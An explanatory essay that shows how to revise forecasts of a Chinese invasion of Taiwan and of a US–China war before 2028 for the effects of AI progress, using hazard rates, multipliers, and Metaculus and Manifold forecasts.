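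When a predicted date passes without an invasion, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who was certain, like Minihan, but only weak evidence against one who gave a low probability. Suppose that in mid-2022 you thought the yearly risk of an invasion was equally likely to be 4 or 20 per cent. The chance of no invasion by December 2026 is about 83 per cent at the lower rate and 37 per cent at the higher. You should now be about 69 per cent confident in the lower rate, which leaves about a 31 per cent chance that the higher one is right.

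### How many of the reasons concern AI

The table lists the main reasons that forecasters and officials gave for raising, lowering or defending their estimates.

| Source | Effect on the risk | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | Higher | Landing barges; Xi's re-election; Taiwan's politics |
| Manifold traders | Higher | American concessions to Russia; Xi's personal commitment |
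| US intelligence agencies, March 2026 | Lower | Preference for peaceful unification; high risk of failure |
| ICDS, March 2026 | Lower | Purge of commanders; Taiwan's politics |
| Continuum Economics, August 2026 | Higher, for a quarantine | Coast guard actions |
| US officials, October 2026 | Lower until 2028 | Purge and delayed readiness; Taiwan's election |
| Liu, October 2026 | Lower | Investment in Fujian; cost of a war |

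None of these 14 reasons concerns AI. Taiwanese politics appears three times and the purges twice.

AI does come up elsewhere in these discussions. A headline beside the Metaculus question in November 2025 described armed "robot wolves" leading a Chinese landing, but the forecast was lower than in October. General Clark talked about cheap autonomous equipment when discussing what the army should buy. American intelligence agencies mention Taiwan's chips as something the world would lose in a war, not as a motive for one.

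AI could still have influenced the forecasts indirectly. If Beijing has concluded from Ukraine that it must win quickly, drones are part of the reason, and many of them now use AI to find their targets. Some forecasters may have allowed for AI without saying so, or thought that its effects cancelled out. But no forecaster in the table argued that a coming shift in power, a race to superintelligence or a threat to China's nuclear deterrent had changed the odds for Taiwan. Adjusting for those dangers would therefore mostly add something the current forecasts leave out.

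## How to revise a 2028 Taiwan forecast for AI

Suppose that in May 2022 someone forecast a 20 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 1 January 2028. As of 6 December 2026, China has not invaded, and AI has advanced faster than many forecasters expected. Updating the forecast takes several steps, the first of which does not involve AI.

### Start with the time that has passed

The forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance of no invasion over 5.66 years. If the hazard rate is constant, the risk of invasion is about 3.9 per cent a year. With 1.07 years left, the chance of no invasion is 0.8 to the power of 1.07/5.66, or 95.9 per cent. The forecast chance of invasion should therefore have fallen from 20 per cent to about 4.1 per cent, even if the forecaster learned nothing new about China.

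The 20 per cent figure is an illustration. The 2022 Metaculus forecasts implied about 19 per cent, which also leaves 4.1 per cent today. The date of the forecast matters much more than that one-point difference.

| Chance of invasion before 2028 | Date of the forecast | What remains on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (illustration) | May 2022 | 4.1% |
| 19% (implied by Metaculus) | Mid-2022 | 4.1% |
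| 20% (Metaculus) | Mid-2025 | 9.1% |
| 10% (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 5.2% |

Someone who treats the 20 per cent forecast made in 2025 as if it were made in 2022 will underestimate the remaining risk by more than half. That error is as large as most of the adjustments for AI that follow.

### Choose a multiplier

The AI multiplier is the factor by which AI raises or lowers the hazard rate. To use two invented values, a multiplier of 0.7 might suit someone who thinks drones will protect Taiwan, and 1.5 might suit someone who thinks Beijing will fear falling behind permanently. The revised chance of no invasion is the original chance raised to the power of the multiplier. With 0.7, the remaining risk falls from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent, and with 1.5 it rises to 6.1 per cent. Someone who finds the two multipliers equally plausible would average the results and get 4.5 per cent, close to the original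 figure.

Multiplying the forecast itself gives almost the same answers here, but it can give impossible probabilities when the risk is high. Doubling a 60 per cent chance would give 120 per cent, whereas doubling the hazard rate behind it gives 84 per cent.

The multiplier also has to be an average over the whole period. If AI doubles the hazard rate only from July 2027, the average multiplier for the 1.07 years is about 1.5. If the doubling starts in December 2027, the average is less than 1.1. A breakthrough shortly before the deadline therefore hardly changes a forecast for 2028, even if it might be dangerous later.

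### Revise only for the surprise

A forecaster in 2022 may already have allowed for AI. Suppose the forecaster saw a 10 per cent chance of fast AI progress and thought it would double the hazard rate. The forecast then included an average factor of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1. If the forecaster now sees a 60 per cent chance of fast progress, the factor should be (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) = 1.6. The hazard rate in the forecast should therefore be multiplied by 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45, which raises the remaining risk from 4.1 to 6.0 per cent. Doubling the hazard rate, which raises the risk to 8.1 per cent, would count the original 10 per cent chance twice and treat fast progress as certain.

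The same method works if AI makes war less likely. If fast progress would halve the hazard rate, the two factors are 0.95 and 0.7, and the remaining risk falls to 3.1 per cent. Someone who thinks doubling and halving are equally likely should revise the forecast only to 4.6 per cent.

The 10 per cent is invented, but it is close to a real figure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7 per cent to AI progress that then happened, and specialists gave it 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki. Forecasters who thought the progress more likely have less to revise. One who started from 24.6 per cent would already have included a factor of about 1.25, so the revision would be a factor of only 1.28 and the new forecast 5.3 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion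 Tournament* compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions and found them about equally accurate overall, so being surprised by AI doesn't make someone a poor forecaster in general.

A real figure to replace the 60 per cent is harder to find. The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts and others for forecasts several times a year. In *Introducing LEAP*, from late 2025, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best described what had happened. Critics pointed out that this is not the same as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and the institute revised its report. An expert who was sure that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance that everybody would and a 77 per cent chance that nobody would. If we use 23 per cent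 anyway, the revision is 1.12 and the remaining risk is 4.6 per cent.

Surveys of when AGI will arrive are even less useful for this step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Even a change that large doesn't tell a forecaster how much likelier fast progress before 2028 has become. The review also leaves open whether the researchers learned something from recent progress or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

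Forecasters can avoid most of this guesswork by giving two numbers at the start, one of them conditional on fast AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a large epidemic caused by people at 0.3 per cent a year, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Forecasters didn't expect AI to do this until 2030, but an OpenAI model matched a group of top virologists within months of the survey. The experts had already given the estimate they would now need. If the Taiwan forecasters of 2022 had also given a number for a world of fast AI progress, nobody would have to guess how far their original forecast accounted for it.

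### From an invasion to a great-power war

To get the chance of a US–China war, we multiply the chance of an invasion by the chance that the United States fights. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that it fights at 66 per cent in 2022. In October 2024 the forecast was 65 per cent on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond with military force?* (2022), with 1,260 forecasters and a typical range of 50 to 75 per cent. The Metaculus figure was 61 per cent a month later and about 62 per cent in 2025. In January 2025, Manifold traders gave a 60 per cent chance that China would fight American forces within a month of attacking Taiwan.

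If an invasion has a 62 per cent chance of leading to a great-power war, a 4.1 per cent chance of invasion implies a 2.6 per cent chance of such a war. Part of that war risk falls after the deadline, because Metaculus counts an American response up to a year after an invasion. For example, an invasion in December 2027 could lead to an American attack in the autumn of 2028.

AI may move the chance that China invades and the chance that America fights in opposite directions, so a single multiplier for "war over Taiwan" could hide both changes. America's need for Taiwanese chips is a reason to defend the island, while the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks at home is a reason to stay out. Suppose AI raises the chance of invasion to 6.0 per cent but lowers the chance of American intervention to 45 per cent. The chance of a great-power war is then 2.7 per cent, almost the same as without AI.

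The two chances also depend on each other, because Beijing is more likely to invade when it expects America to stay out. Suppose that half the time America looks 80 per cent likely to fight and the chance of invasion is 2 per cent, and the other half it looks 40 per cent likely to fight and the chance of invasion is 6 per cent. America's average chance of fighting is 60 per cent, but it would respond to only half of the invasions, because most would happen when it looked less likely to fight. Multiplying the average chance of invasion by 60 per cent would therefore overstate the risk of a great-power war. Using a poll about American resolve in general can lead to this error, but the Metaculus question avoids it because it is about what America will do if an invasion happens.

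A blockade could also start a war. The Metaculus forecast of a 40 per cent chance of a blockade before 2030 implies about a 12 per cent chance during the 1.07 years that remain. If one blockade in ten (an invented figure) led to fighting between China and the United States, the chance of a great-power war starting with a blockade would be about 1.2 per cent. Some of those blockades would turn into invasions, so this risk overlaps with the invasion risk and we can't simply add the two.

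Forecasts that ask about a US–China war directly provide a check. The last column assumes a constant yearly risk.

| Question on Metaculus | Forecast | Date of the forecast | Equivalent risk over 1.07 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warfare before 2027 | 2.5% | September 2025 | 2.1% |
| At least 100 deaths in US–China conflicts before 2050 | 49% | October 2025 | 2.9% |
| US–China war before 2035 | 5% | November 2025 | 0.6% |

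The first two agree well with the 2.6 per cent. The last, from will_aldred's *US-China war before 2035?* (2024), had only 22 forecasters and is very hard to reconcile with the crowd's other forecasts. In mid-2025 Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion before 2035 a 41 per cent chance, and multiplying that by 62 per cent gives a 25 per cent chance of American military action over Taiwan alone. The questions may define war differently, or the small group may have been less worried.

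Definitions can produce even stranger results. Barnett's *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (2020), a Metaculus question, covers wars between any two of the ten biggest military spenders. Metaculus resolved it with a date of 21 April 2024, so by the question's rules a great-power war has already begun. This is presumably because Ukraine was by then spending enough for Russia's war there to meet the definition.

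### Don't apply the revision to a new price

In May 2026, Manifold traders gave an invasion before 2030 a 32 per cent chance. Applying the revision of 1.45 would raise that to 43 per cent, but the price could already include much of the increase, because the traders had seen most of the AI progress that surprised the forecaster of 2022. If the traders thought fast AI progress 50 per cent likely and you think it 60 per cent likely, the correct factor is only 1.6/1.5, and the forecast rises to 34 per cent.

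That assumes the traders took AI into account, but forecasters hardly ever mention it when they explain their Taiwan forecasts. If the traders ignored it completely, the full factor of 1.6 would apply and the forecast would be 46 per cent. But traders who had considered AI and decided that its effects cancelled out might not mention it either. A reasonable adjustment to a 2026 price lies between these extremes, and a forecaster should say how much of AI's effect they assume the price already includes.

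An old forecast, by contrast, needs revising for both AI and everything else that has happened since. If the purge of Chinese generals and the wait for Taiwan's election have cut the hazard rate to 0.6 times what it was (again an invented figure), the 6.0 per cent falls to 3.6. In this example, events in Beijing and Taipei lower the forecast by more than AI raises it.

### The end of 2028

A forecast for "by the end of 2028" covers 2.07 years instead of 1.07. With a constant hazard rate, the resulting probabilities are nearly twice as high.

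| Calculation | Before 1 January 2028 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion, time alone | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| Invasion, AI multiplier of 0.7 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Invasion, AI multiplier of 1.5 | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Invasion, revised for surprise (1.45) | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Great-power war through an invasion, same revision, 62% chance that the US fights | 3.7% | 6.9% |

The rate is probably not constant. The American officials quoted in The Straits Times think the danger will grow in 2028 if Taiwan re-elects its governing party. To include this, suppose that the hazard rate in 2027 is half the 2022 rate. Suppose also that the governing party has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that the rate in 2028 will be double the 2022 rate if it wins and half if it loses. The chance of invasion is then about 2 per cent before 2028 and about 7 per cent by the end of 2028. This total is close to the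 7.8 per cent in the table, but most of the risk falls in 2028.

AI is also likely to matter more in 2028 than in 2027. With invented multipliers of 1.2 for 2027 and 1.6 for 2028, the total rises to about 11 per cent. Three-quarters or more of the increase comes from 2028, because the larger multiplier applies in the year with the higher political risk, so a forecast that covers only the period before 2028 would miss most of it.

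Some arguments support other patterns. Trump said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while Trump was in office. That would cover all of 2028, but nothing binds Xi to it. Some of the officials think Beijing may want to see the result of the American election in November 2028, because American voters have turned against military action abroad, but one says Beijing sees little difference between the two parties on Taiwan. Air University's *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* argues that an invasion is likely within one to three years, because 11 of the 13 factors it considers would be worse for China after that.

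In mid-2025 the Metaculus crowd also expected the danger to come early. Its forecasts imply a risk of about 8 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, 6 or 7 per cent in 2028 and 2029, and 3 or 4 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. This differs greatly from the flat pattern of 2022. If fear of advanced AI had driven the forecasts, the crowd should have rated the later years as more dangerous, unless it expected AI to transform the balance of power almost at once.

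### A war for other reasons

A useful test of the method is *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which argues that a war may come before either government takes AGI seriously. Its reasons are the ones people gave before the AI boom: the military build-up, demographic decline and Xi's age. The essay points out that most AI forecasts either leave out a Taiwan war or treat it as a war about AI. In one scenario it mentions, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI.

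The arithmetic supports the author's main point. If AI multiplies the average hazard rate by 1.6, then 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent, of the risk exists only because of AI, and the other 62.5 per cent would exist without it. AI would have to more than double the average rate before it accounted for most of the risk. A forecaster can therefore accept the revision of 1.45 and still expect a war, if it comes, to be about something other than AI.

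The essay is less convincing as a reason to use a multiplier of exactly 1. Better drones can change leaders' plans, and jammed or misread sensors can make a clash at sea worse, whether or not those leaders believe in AGI. Trump and Xi also discussed AI more than once in 2026, although governments can set up an incident channel without thinking that AI will decide who dominates the world. The author accepts that the argument weakens for anyone confident that superintelligence will be close before 2030.

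When the essay appeared, Manifold traders put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The author thought the 22 per cent figure was perhaps a bit high and had bet against it.

The essay's warning about causation matters more for the method. A war would slow AI progress, so the two are correlated even if AI has no effect on the decision to fight. Traders on Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave only an 18 per cent chance that a war would speed AI up, though few people had traded. The essay also considers that leaders might realise the importance of AGI during a war that began for other reasons, and then attack chip factories and data centres. In that case, AI would have made the war worse without making it more likely to start.

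### Forecasts that assume AGI

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. In 2024, 36 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* gave a median answer of 10 per cent and an average of 13.5 per cent. Their answers were spread from about 3 to 20 per cent. By October 2025 the question had 60 forecasters and Metaculus showed 8 per cent.

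These answers look high compared with the crowd's forecast of March 2023, which gave a 20 per cent chance of a third world war before 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4 per cent for any five years, so the arrival of AGI seems to be associated with a risk of world war two to two and a half times as high. But the earlier forecast already included worlds in which AGI arrives before 2050, and different people answered the two questions. The newer question is whether there "will have been" a world war, which might include one that began before AGI. Neither question is about Taiwan, and a US–China naval war that ended after a month might not count as a world war.

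*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the LEAP panel in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5 and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

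This fivefold increase applies only to catastrophes related to AI, so it would be wrong to use it as an AI multiplier for war. If progress is slow, experts attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI, which suggests a total risk of roughly 7 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress, the total was 15 per cent. The risk from all causes therefore about doubles, although dividing one median by another gives only a rough answer. Even this doubling is not specific to war, because the total also includes pandemics and rogue AI.

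None of these forecasts shows that AGI causes war. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war over Taiwan before 2030, and AI has no influence on it. AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if there is no war, but only 20 per cent if there is one, because war stops the chip factories. If AGI arrives by 2030, the chance that there has been a war is 0.04/0.44, or 9 per cent. If it does not, the chance is 0.16/0.56, or 29 per cent. Someone who saw only those last two figures might conclude that AGI prevents war, but the difference comes entirely from war's effect on chip production.

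A hidden common cause can mislead forecasters in the other direction. Intense rivalry between Washington and Beijing might both speed up AI spending and make war more likely. War would then be more common in worlds with early AGI, even if AGI did not contribute to it.

In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* gave an invasion a 10 per cent chance if China formally renounced force and 41 per cent if it didn't. A government willing to sign such a renunciation would probably have lost interest in an invasion already, so persuading Beijing to sign one would not by itself remove three-quarters of the risk.

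Forecasting questions can get closer to AI's causal effect on war by asking about it directly. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* asks whether, before 2030, any country will attack another, or threaten to, explicitly because of the other's progress in AI. Traders put the chance at 59 per cent, but there were only about ten of them, and a threat alone would count. A better question for revising a forecast would ask the same people for the chance of an invasion, a blockade and a US–China war by the end of 2028, first with AI frozen at its present level and then with AI advancing as fast as they expect. The ratio of the two hazard rates would be the AI multiplier.
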